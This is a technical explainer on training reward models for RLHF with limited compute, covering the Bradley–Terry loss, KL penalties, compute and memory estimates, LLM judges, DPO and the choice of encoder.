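# Training reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback with limited compute

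## What a reward model is and how it is trained

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a score that reflects how much people would prefer it. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. RLHF uses a reward model because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, and one training run can produce hundreds of thousands of answers, far more than people could rate.

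Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended it to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The later project produced InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. Lambert calls the InstructGPT recipe the foundation of modern RLHF in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, though the leading laboratories have since added a good deal to it. They now also reward answers that a program can check, as in mathematics, and some use distillation to merge several specialist models into one by training it on their predictions. Such recipes still use preference-trained reward models. For example, the final training stage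 of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used them for general questions.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

A language model reads and writes tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far, picks one, and repeats. A model that has only learned to continue web text may continue a question with more questions. The first stage of RLHF, supervised fine-tuning, therefore trains it further on answers written by people. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained on about 13,000 prompts with example answers. The resulting model is the starting policy, "policy" being the reinforcement learning term for the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

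Stiennon and colleagues describe two weaknesses of training by imitation alone. The training loss does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. It also pushes the model to imitate the poor examples along with the good ones.

The second stage collects preferences. The policy generates two answers to one prompt, a labeler picks the better one, and the recorded choice is called a preference pair. InstructGPT's labelers worked faster by ranking four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 prompts gave several hundred thousand pairs. Most of the answers came from supervised policies, and some came from policies already being trained with reinforcement learning. Answers are called on-policy if they come from the policy being trained, rather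 than from other models or people.

The labels are noisy. Two InstructGPT labelers looking at the same pair agreed 72.6% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%.

### The network that produces the score

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps one to several thousand numbers. Each layer then updates every vector in two steps. Attention mixes in information from other tokens' vectors, giving more weight to the more relevant ones, and then a small network transforms each vector separately. By the last layer, a token's vector reflects the passage around it. A vector that represents a whole text is called an embedding.

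A reward model can be built on either a decoder or an encoder, because it only reads finished answers. In a decoder, the kind of transformer that generates text, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, since later tokens do not exist yet during generation. In an encoder, such as BERT or its descendants DeBERTa and ModernBERT, each token also attends to the tokens after it. In the sentence "The bank was steep", an encoder can therefore use "steep" to infer that "bank" means a riverbank, while a decoder computes its vector for "bank" without access to "steep".

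To turn a transformer into a reward model, one adds a scoring head, a small final layer that uses learned weights to compute a weighted sum of the entries in a single vector. Stiennon and colleagues added a head with random starting weights to their supervised model. In a decoder, the head reads the last token's vector, because only that token has attended to the whole prompt and answer. Texts in a batch are usually padded to equal length, so the code in Lambert looks up the last real token. In BERT-style encoders, the head reads the vector of a special token at the start of the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) treats the two designs as structurally identical. It gives the usual range of sizes as 350 million parameters (learned weights), for the encoder DeBERTa-v3-large, to about 70 billion, with larger models generally handling unfamiliar text better. A model of any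 size produces one score per forward pass, which is a single run of the text through the network.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Preference pairs contain no scores, only choices. The link between the two is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons; the Elo ratings of chess players rest on the same formula. If answers A and B to one prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

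$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives the second, which is the logistic function of the difference in scores, written $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. Training searches for the network weights that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice that means minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

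$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1.0, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeler had chosen the other answer, the same scores would give a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31.

| Preferred score minus rejected score | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Strength of the correction |
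|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The last column is one minus the probability, which scales how much each pair changes the scores during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* likens this to an automatic search for hard examples, because pairs that the model already ranks confidently in the labeled order soon stop contributing. However, a mislabeled pair also looks like a hard example, and it has the most effect when the model has ranked the two answers correctly.

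Pairs from one ranking overlap. If nine answers are ranked, each appears in eight of the 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the model overfitted within a single pass over the data, fitting its training pairs at the expense of new ones. They then processed all the pairs from each prompt together and averaged their losses. This improved validation accuracy and reduced computation, since the 36 pairs needed only nine forward passes. A second pass over the data still did harm, and Lambert describes a single pass as the most common practice.

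It is not immediately obvious why a formula for ranking players should also suit answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that the formula follows from three assumptions. The first is that every answer has a fixed true value. The second is that each labeler perceives the value of each answer with a personal bias and picks the answer that then looks better. The third is that the difference between a labeler's biases on the two answers follows a logistic distribution. Assuming a normal distribution instead would give a slightly different formula, and the choice between them is largely a matter of convenience.

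They also note a difference between the two uses. Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models, collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is ample for estimating one score for each. An answer in a preference dataset is typically compared only once, with one other answer, and no method could estimate its score from that single result. The reward model instead predicts scores from the text, so what it learns from one pair carries over to similar answers. The quality of the network's representation of text therefore matters as much as the loss.

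### The arbitrary zero point

Add 5 to both scores in the example. They become 6.2 and 5.2, the difference is still 1.0, and the probability and the loss are still 0.73 and 0.31. In general, for any constant $c$,

$$\sigma\big((r_A + c) - (r_B + c)\big) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts without changing the loss. A score of 6.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a 6.2 on one prompt and a 1.2 on another do not show that the first answer is better. The loss does fix the scale of the scores, because doubling both would widen the difference to 2.0 and raise the probability to 0.88.

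Both OpenAI projects set the zero point by hand after training the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labelers' demonstrations. Each project shifted every score by the same amount, so the score differences between prompts did not change.

Those differences can carry information about answer quality. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled four answers to each of 378 prompts and used six open reward models to select the highest-scoring 30%. People had rated every answer for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The answers each model selected averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of other, separately generated answers to the same prompt. This did not change the order of answers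 within any prompt, but the average rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest falls were in models trained on preference pairs, whose loss leaves the offset free. The Bradley–Terry loss therefore does not guarantee that offsets will carry information about quality. A model used to filter a dataset across prompts is better trained for that purpose. In a comparison of models with 1.7 billion parameters, one trained to match people's ratings, including each prompt's average, selected answers rated 0.18 points higher than those selected by a Bradley–Terry model.

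### Optimising the policy

The last stage trains the policy while the reward model stays frozen. For each sampled prompt, the policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm updates the policy's weights. Most algorithms for this stage are policy gradient methods, such as PPO, RLOO and GRPO. They make sampled answers that score above a baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely, in proportion to the distance from the baseline. One such baseline is the average score of other answers to the same prompt. With that baseline, a constant added to every score for a prompt cancels here too.

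The score is not the whole reward. For prompt $x$ and answer $y$, Stiennon and colleagues used

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is a frozen copy of the supervised model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the answers that the trained policy generates, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point; its unit is the nat, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical.

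If training has made the answer with a score of 1.2 about 150 times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm of that ratio is about 5. At $\beta$ = 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, the penalty is 0.1 and the reward is 1.1. At $\beta$ = 0.2, the penalty is 1.0 and the reward is 0.2, which is no more than the rival answer would earn if its probability had not changed.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second purpose matters more when the reward model is weak, because its scores can keep rising after real quality has stopped improving, a problem called over-optimisation. Most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty in 2026, but Lambert reports that many projects have switched it off when training on checkable problems.

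Best-of-N uses the same scores without any reinforcement learning. It samples N answers to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores affects this choice, which is why Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need not recover true values as long as it ranks answers correctly. A policy gradient also depends on the size of the differences between scores, so a correct order is not quite enough for policy-gradient training.

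### Accuracy and compute

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. Random guessing would get 50%. The size of the difference between the two scores does not affect the result. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and repeatedly trained reward models on data from four of them. These models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of labelers in the remaining group with 69.6%.

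Those figures are better than they look, because the labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. If labelers judge independently, even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match a single labeler's choice in only 73% to 84% of such pairs. The upper figure applies if labelers split in the same proportion on every pair, and the lower one if they are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest.

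RewardBench is a public test that Lambert calls the first benchmark for reward models. The model must score the better of two answers higher, so random guessing scores 50%. In most of its successor, RewardBench 2, the model must pick the best of four answers, which lowers the score from guessing to 25%.

A reward model uses compute both during training and each time it scores an answer afterward. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts with four to nine answers each, or between 130,000 and 300,000 answers in all. Each answer had to be scored and also required a backward pass to work out how the weights should change. Reinforcement learning then required scoring 256,000 answers for each InstructGPT policy, and best-of-N requires N scores for every prompt for as long as anyone uses it. Memory is also a constraint, because the reward model is usually held in memory with the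 policy and its frozen copy, and PPO adds a fourth network that estimates future reward.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a single reward model of 6 billion parameters and used it for all their policies, including the one with 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model had the potential to reach a lower validation loss, but they found that its training was less stable and that using it in PPO took far more compute. In their preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies.

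## Estimating the cost and deciding whether to train a reward model

A few multiplications are enough to estimate the compute and memory a reward model needs, and a few more to compare their cost with the price of labels. Training a small reward model is cheap. It is often harder to decide whether an existing reward model, or a method that doesn't need one, would work better.

### Counting operations

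The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, a single multiplication or addition. In a forward pass, every weight multiplies one number and the product joins a running sum, so each token costs 2 operations per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which costs twice as much. For each matrix of weights, it computes one product to find how the weights should change and a second, equally large, to carry the error back to the layer before. With $P$ parameters and $D$ tokens,

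$$\text{training} \approx 6PD \qquad \text{scoring} \approx 2PD$$

This derivation follows *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model. The estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), and a university course was still teaching it in March (Farhadi and Pratt, 2026). The estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens inside attention, which grow with the length of the text. For a text of $n$ tokens and vectors of $d$ numbers, How To Scale Your Model puts the omitted share at about $n/(8d)$. At 512 tokens, that is 8% for a small encoder with vectors of 768 numbers and under 2% for a decoder with vectors of 4,096.

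*DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, the documentation for a small open reward model, describes a typical run on one graphics card. The developer trained the model for one pass over 60,700 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset labeled by an AI model. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt, and the prompt plus either answer was limited to 512 tokens, so the run processed at most 60,700 × 2 × 512, or about 62 million tokens.

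The network was DeBERTa-v3-base, a 12-layer encoder with 184 million parameters, according to Keras' *DebertaV3Backbone model* page. More than half of those are in the vocabulary table, which stores one vector per token. Looking up a vector takes almost no computation, and Kaplan and colleagues leave the table out of $P$ in their estimate. Their formula for the remaining parameters, 12 × layers × $d^2$, gives 12 × 12 × 768², or 85 million.

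Training the encoder thus takes about 6 × 85 million × 62 million = 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. A decoder with 8 billion parameters needs 3.0 × 10¹⁸, over 90 times as many, although the ratio of total parameters is only 43. (The decoder has a vocabulary table too, but in Llama 3.1 8B it holds only about half a billion parameters.)

According to *transformer math*, a 2023 guide from the open research group EleutherAI, an A100, a data-centre graphics card, should reach 120 trillion operations per second in training. At that speed, the encoder would take 4 minutes to train and the decoder 7 hours. The encoder takes longer in practice because small networks processing short texts leave more of the card idle.

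### Counting memory

Memory often rules out a model that the operation count would allow. Most training runs use mixed precision: the card computes with 16-bit numbers but keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, because rounding would otherwise swallow small updates. Adam, the usual optimiser, also stores two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient (the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss) and one of the gradient's square. *ZeRO* (2019) adds these up as follows:

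- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit copy
- 8 bytes for Adam's two averages

The sum is 16 bytes per parameter, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses that figure. Training entirely in 32-bit numbers also takes 16 bytes per parameter. *Infra Math for LLM Training* (2025) describes 16-bit weights with 32-bit gradients as the current standard, which would raise the sum to 18.

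At 16 bytes per parameter, training the encoder takes 2.9 gigabytes of memory and training the 8-billion-parameter decoder takes 128 gigabytes. These figures include the whole vocabulary table, because its entries have gradients and optimizer averages like any other weight.

Activations come on top. These are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass needs again. For training on one card, EleutherAI gives their size in bytes as

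$$n\,b\,d\,L\left(34 + \frac{5an}{d}\right)$$

where $b$ is the number of texts in a batch, $L$ the number of layers and $a$ the number of attention heads, the parallel attention computations within a layer. The last term comes from tables that hold a weight for every pair of tokens. Because of it, doubling the length of the texts more than doubles the memory. A 512-token text takes about 0.35 gigabytes in the encoder and 3.6 in a decoder shaped like Llama 3.1 8B.

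Recomputation lowers these figures by storing only the input to each layer and computing the rest again during the backward pass. This adds at most one forward pass, which raises the 6 operations to at most 8.

| | Encoder, 184 million | Decoder, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to train on 62 million tokens | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Time at 120 trillion operations per second | 4 minutes | 7 hours |
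| Weights, gradients and Adam | 2.9 GB | 128 GB |
| Activations for 16 pairs | 11 GB | 116 GB |
| The same with full recomputation | 0.3 GB | 4.3 GB |
| Operations to score one 512-token text | 8.7 × 10¹⁰ | 8.2 × 10¹² |
| Memory for scoring, with 20% overhead | 0.4 GB | 19 GB |

The encoder fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card, such as the RTX 3090 in the UltraFeedback run, but the decoder does not fit even on an 80-gigabyte A100. Storing Adam's averages in 8 bits reduces the 16 bytes per parameter to 10, but that still takes 80 gigabytes and leaves no room for activations. Splitting the original 128 gigabytes across two A100s puts 64 on each, plus activations, which is feasible with recomputation. Someone with a single card would more likely use LoRA, which freezes the large weight matrices and so needs no gradients or averages for them.

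### Labels, training and scoring

Human labels cost far more than either run. *The Economics of Alignment*, a rough guide from a personal blog post, uses a range of $0.30 to $0.67 per preference pair. At those prices, 60,700 pairs cost between $18,000 and $41,000. At an assumed $2 an hour, seven hours on an A100 cost $14. Even if the decoder ran at a tenth of the estimated speed, training it would cost less than 1% of the lower labelling estimate. *RLTHF* (2025) points out that confidential data makes labelling even more expensive, because few people may be allowed to read a customer's records.

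Published preference data removes the labelling cost, so the recurring compute for scoring matters more. Training on one text takes as many operations as scoring three, so the whole UltraFeedback run takes as many as scoring about 364,000 texts. Scoring the 256,000 answers that InstructGPT's reinforcement learning required would take about 70% as much compute as that run. A best-of-N service with N = 16 scores 16 answers per prompt, so its scoring would exceed the training compute after about 23,000 prompts.

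How much computation the scorer adds depends on its size relative to the policy. In reinforcement learning, each token of an answer takes about 10 operations per policy parameter: 2 to generate it, 2 for the frozen copy to compute its probability, and 6 to train on it. If the policy has 8 billion parameters, a scorer of the same size adds 20% to this and the encoder adds about 0.2%. Best-of-N doesn't train the policy, so the large scorer roughly doubles the operations, while the encoder adds only about 1%. The time taken less than doubles, because a scorer reads all the tokens of an answer in parallel, while a policy must write them one at a time.

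Labels therefore take up most of the budget when people have to produce them. During reinforcement learning, most of the cost comes from the policy. In a long-running best-of-N service, the reward model's size affects the total cost much more than its training does.

### Answers that a program can check

Some tasks need no reward model. A program can compare a math answer with the known solution, or run code against tests. These checks use almost no compute, and their results do not depend on the answer's style.

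Learned scorers can be poor at such checks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 160 prompts with an exact constraint, such as answering without the letter u. One of the four answers to each prompt obeyed the constraint, which the researchers checked with short programs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top-ranked scorer overall, picked the right answer 66% of the time, and many strong models did so less than 50% of the time.

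Programs also have trouble with free-form text. In the mathematics part of the same test, Malik and colleagues checked every item by hand because software for extracting final answers was too brittle. The larger limitation, emphasised in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is that simple rules often cannot capture what people prefer. A program can count the words in a condolence letter but cannot tell whether the letter is tactful. A project with both kinds of task can use programs for the prompts they can check and a reward model for the rest.

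### Published reward models

A newcomer will struggle to train a reward model for general helpfulness that beats the ones already free to download. Liu and colleagues released eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on 26 million preference pairs. One pass over that dataset with the largest model would take about four months on one A100 if every text were 512 tokens long.

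The table shows some of the RewardBench 2 results that Malik and colleagues report. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Scorer | Overall | Exact constraints | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 77.7 | 57.5 | 85.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 as a judge | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 |
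| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 4 billion | 75.5 | 46.3 | 73.2 |
| Malik and colleagues' own, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 72.8 | 44.4 | 61.7 |

The last row is the best guide to what a careful team can expect from public data. Malik and colleagues tried several base models, datasets and training settings, but their 8-billion-parameter model scored 11 points below the Skywork model built on the same Llama family. The smaller Skywork models are also useful. Liu and colleagues report that the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 61.3 on RewardBench 2. Its average over seven tests was 70.9, compared with 70.4 for GPT-4o as a judge and 71.6 for a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

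A published model, however, has learned the preferences in its training data, which may differ from those of a hospital or a law firm. Comparing several published models is a weak safeguard, since Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 on the first RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. Labeling a few hundred pairs from one's own task and measuring accuracy on those is more informative. Labeling 500 pairs would cost $150 to $335 at the prices above, and an accuracy near 70% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. A model that scores well may still be unsuitable for policy-gradient training if it comes from a different model family than the policy.

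### Language models as judges

A general language model can also judge answers in place of a labeler. Given instructions, a prompt and two or more answers, it picks the best answer or grades each one. This needs no preference data or training, and changing the criteria only requires rewriting the instructions.

Such judges no longer generally trail trained reward models on benchmarks, although Lambert writes that they tend to. Gemini 2.5 Pro came fifth of the 21 leading scorers that Malik and colleagues listed, and newer models do better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, used a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, in which guessing scores 50%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 92.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 91.1%, while an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2024 scored 79.7%. They did not test the stronger Skywork-Reward-V2, so the comparison doesn't show whether the best small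 scorers have fallen behind too.

The main drawback is the price of each judgement. If a judge reads 1,000 tokens for each of 256,000 answers, every dollar per million tokens adds $256 to the cost of a single reinforcement learning run, not counting what the judge writes. Verdicts can also be awkward to turn into rewards. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 calls. Grading each answer separately takes eight, but if all the grades are the same, the answers contribute nothing to a policy gradient that uses their average grade as its baseline.

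Judges also make systematic errors. The standard instructions that Lambert reproduces tell the judge not to favour longer answers or the answer that comes first. *RLTHF* adds that results vary with the wording of the instructions and the difficulty of the task, and that the examples a judge finds hard are often the ones that matter most for a specialised model. A team could therefore send the uncertain cases to people and leave the rest to the judge.

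### Generative reward models

A generative reward model is a language model trained to judge responses. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) explains that an early version, GenRM (Mahan et al., 2024), needs no scoring head because it uses the probability the model assigns to the next token as the preference.

Written reasoning lets the model work through a problem before grading the answers. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind, Mix-GRM, on 30,000 examples. It averaged 79.4% on five tests, compared with 76.5% for the 2024 Skywork model, which produces only a score. Mix-GRM led by 10 points on RM-Bench but trailed by 2 on both versions of RewardBench. In the first stage of training, a model that learned to consider many criteria got better at judging matters of taste and worse at judging correctness. Training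 a model to work through the problem first had the opposite result.

A small reward model trained on better data can outscore a much larger one that writes out its reasoning. In results that Liu and colleagues collected, the smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters and writes no reasoning, scored 74.5 on the RMB benchmark. DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model with 27 billion parameters, scored 69.0. DeepSeek-GRM did better on the first RewardBench, scoring 88.5 to the Skywork model's 85.2.

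Mix-GRM generates about 730 tokens per verdict. When judging two 512-token texts, it therefore needs about 1.7 times as many operations as a scorer of the same size reading the same texts. The increase in delay is much larger, because the 730 tokens require 730 consecutive passes through the network. In a reinforcement learning loop, this can delay policy training at every step.

Generative reward models may need fewer labels. Zhao and colleagues started from 3,000 preference pairs and had a language model write several judgements of each. They then trained the model to prefer judgements that reached the labeled verdict over the others. Each correct judgement is matched with each incorrect one for the same pair, so two correct and three incorrect judgements yield six training examples. They report results on par with models trained on large datasets, so the method would be attractive when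 each label requires a doctor or a lawyer.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate scorer. It starts from the KL-penalised reward that reinforcement learning maximises. The policy that maximises it exactly has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

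An answer becomes more likely than it was at the start in proportion to the exponential of its score. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss ignores any such constant, so the log-ratio can take the place of the score:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{preferred}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{preferred}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

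If training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, then with $\beta$ = 0.1 the difference inside the brackets is 0.14. The modelled probability of the recorded choice is then only 0.53, so training continues to raise the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

DPO takes about 8 operations per parameter per token, 6 for training and 2 for running the frozen copy of the policy. With an 8-billion-parameter policy and the 62 million tokens of the UltraFeedback run, it would take 9 hours on an A100 at the speed given earlier. Reinforcement learning on 256,000 answers of 512 tokens would take at least 24 hours, and in practice much longer because generation is slow. Training the reward model would add to that time.

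Training a separate reward model and running PPO may improve results only slightly over DPO. Malik and colleagues compared the two from the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. DPO raised the average to 60.3. The best PPO run scored higher, but it was selected from runs with 17 reward models and various settings, which favours PPO in the comparison.

DPO still needs preference labels, which a reward model or judge can supply. Zhang and colleagues used five generative reward models to pick the pairs for DPO. On two tests of instruction following, the policy's average win rate rose from 5.3% to between 10.5% and 12.1%, so the choice of reward model mattered much less than whether the policy was trained with DPO. But DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, and it does not produce a small scorer that takes little compute to run for best-of-N or data filtering.

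### When to train a new one

Training a reward model makes most sense when a project needs a very large number of scores for preferences that no published model has learned. A large judge model may be able to apply those preferences from instructions alone, but running it on every answer may take too much compute. In that case, it can label a dataset once, and the project can train a small encoder on the labels. Labeling 60,700 pairs with an 8-billion-parameter generative model takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, a little over half as many as training a scorer of that size. Each later comparison by the encoder takes less than a hundredth of the operations the generative model would need.

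The encoder also learns the judge's mistakes. According to its documentation, the DeBERTa scorer favours long, elaborate answers, a known bias of the AI-written labels in UltraFeedback. A few hundred human labels, kept out of training, are the cheapest way to measure how much such a bias affects the task.

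## Choosing the network that reads the text

A reward model takes nearly all its weights from a network already trained on a large amount of text. That network determines the reward model's size, the longest text it can read and most of the compute needed to run it. It also affects accuracy, although the preference data can matter more. On a small budget, the realistic options are an encoder with 100 to 450 million parameters or a decoder with 0.5 to 8 billion.

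### Four families of encoder

RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019, has the plainest design, in which every token attends to every other. Attention alone does not account for word order, so RoBERTa adds a learned vector for each position to the vector of the token there. It has vectors for only 512 positions, so users must cut longer texts.

Beltagy, Peters and Cohan built Longformer from RoBERTa's weights in 2020 to read up to 4,096 tokens. Most tokens attend only to their neighbours, while a few chosen tokens attend to the whole text. The computation needed for attention therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than the square of its length. Researchers have used Longformer as the reward model in policy-training experiments.

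Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3, from 2021, uses full attention but treats position differently. In ordinary attention, each token has a query vector and a key vector. Multiplying token $i$'s query by token $j$'s key gives a score that decides how much information $i$ takes from $j$. DeBERTa adds two terms, which Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ModernELECTRA*, write as

$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j + C_{i,\delta(i,j)} + P_{j,\delta(i,j)}$$

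where $\delta(i,j)$ is the distance between the two tokens, in steps that get coarser as it grows. $C$ depends on the content of token $i$ and the distance, and $P$ on the content of token $j$ and the distance. The word "very", for example, can learn to attend to whatever comes directly after it.

*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, an encoder that borrows several improvements from recent decoders and reads up to 8,192 tokens. Each token attends to the whole text in every third layer and only within a window of 128 tokens in the other layers. On an 8,192-token text, a windowed layer compares about 1 million pairs of tokens instead of 67 million. ModernBERT was trained on 2 trillion tokens of mostly English text, and was the only encoder in the paper's comparison whose training text included program code.

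How much the length limit matters depends on the data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that the preferred texts in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of labeled conversations, average 956 characters. That is roughly 200 to 240 tokens, so most fit within a 512-token limit. The longest has 10,991 characters and would need more than 2,000 tokens.

DeBERTa-v3 also learned language differently from the other three, which learned by restoring hidden tokens. For DeBERTa-v3, a small second network replaced some tokens with plausible alternatives, and the main network learned to mark every token as original or replaced. Shtopko and colleagues explain that this teaches a model to tell near-synonyms apart, which helps with classification. But the last layer only has to record one yes-or-no answer per token, so it can discard much of the information that makes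 a good embedding.

Warner and colleagues' results fit this account. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, DeBERTa-v3-large averaged 91.4, ModernBERT-large 90.4 and RoBERTa-large 88.9. When they fine-tuned the same models to find relevant documents by comparing embeddings, DeBERTa-v3-large scored 25.6 and ModernBERT-large 44.0. Scoring an answer is more like classification than search, so DeBERTa-v3's weakness at search may do little harm if the whole encoder is trained, but it is a good reason not to put a scoring head on a frozen DeBERTa-v3.

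### Memory and speed

Warner and colleagues measured how many 512-token texts each encoder could process at once on an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and how fast it processed them. The last column is for texts of varying length, averaging 256 tokens.

| Encoder | Parameters | Texts per batch | Tokens per second, equal lengths | Tokens per second, mixed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
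| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 664 | 180,000 | 90,000 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 183 million | 236 | 70,000 | 35,000 |
| ModernBERT-base | 149 million | 1,604 | 148,000 | 147,000 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 460 | 42,000 | 21,000 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 434 million | 134 | 25,000 | 12,000 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | 770 | 52,000 | 53,000 |

RoBERTa and DeBERTa lose half their speed on mixed lengths because they also compute vectors for the padding. ModernBERT removes the padding first.

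The batch sizes imply that DeBERTa-v3 needs 6.8 times as much memory per text as ModernBERT at the base size and 5.7 times as much at the large size. The main cause is the two distance terms. DeBERTa's usual code writes out each term for every pair of tokens, which for a 512-token text means 3.1 million numbers per term in every layer of the base model. The fast attention programs that other transformers use work through the pairs in small blocks and never store the full table, but they have no place for the extra terms. (The 11 gigabytes of activations estimated earlier for 16 pairs assume ordinary attention, so the usual DeBERTa code probably needs more.)

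FlashDeBERTa, a free library that Shtopko and colleagues described in November 2026, removes part of this disadvantage. It computes DeBERTa's attention, including the distance terms, in small blocks. It loads existing DeBERTa-v3 weights and reproduces the outputs of the usual code. At 512 tokens, the base model used 59% less activation memory to read a batch and ran 2.3 times as fast. A training step used 54% less memory and ran 1.6 times as fast, but at 256 tokens or fewer it was no faster than before.

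They compared FlashDeBERTa only with the usual DeBERTa code, and on a different graphics card from the one in the table. If the savings carry over, DeBERTa-v3 would read 512-token texts about as fast as ModernBERT but would still need 2.4 to 2.8 times as much memory.

FlashDeBERTa makes more difference on longer texts. The usual code ran out of memory when training on four texts of 4,096 tokens, while FlashDeBERTa trained on texts of 8,192 tokens with 12 gigabytes of memory. However, DeBERTa-v3 was trained on much shorter texts, so it may not judge long answers well even if it can process them.

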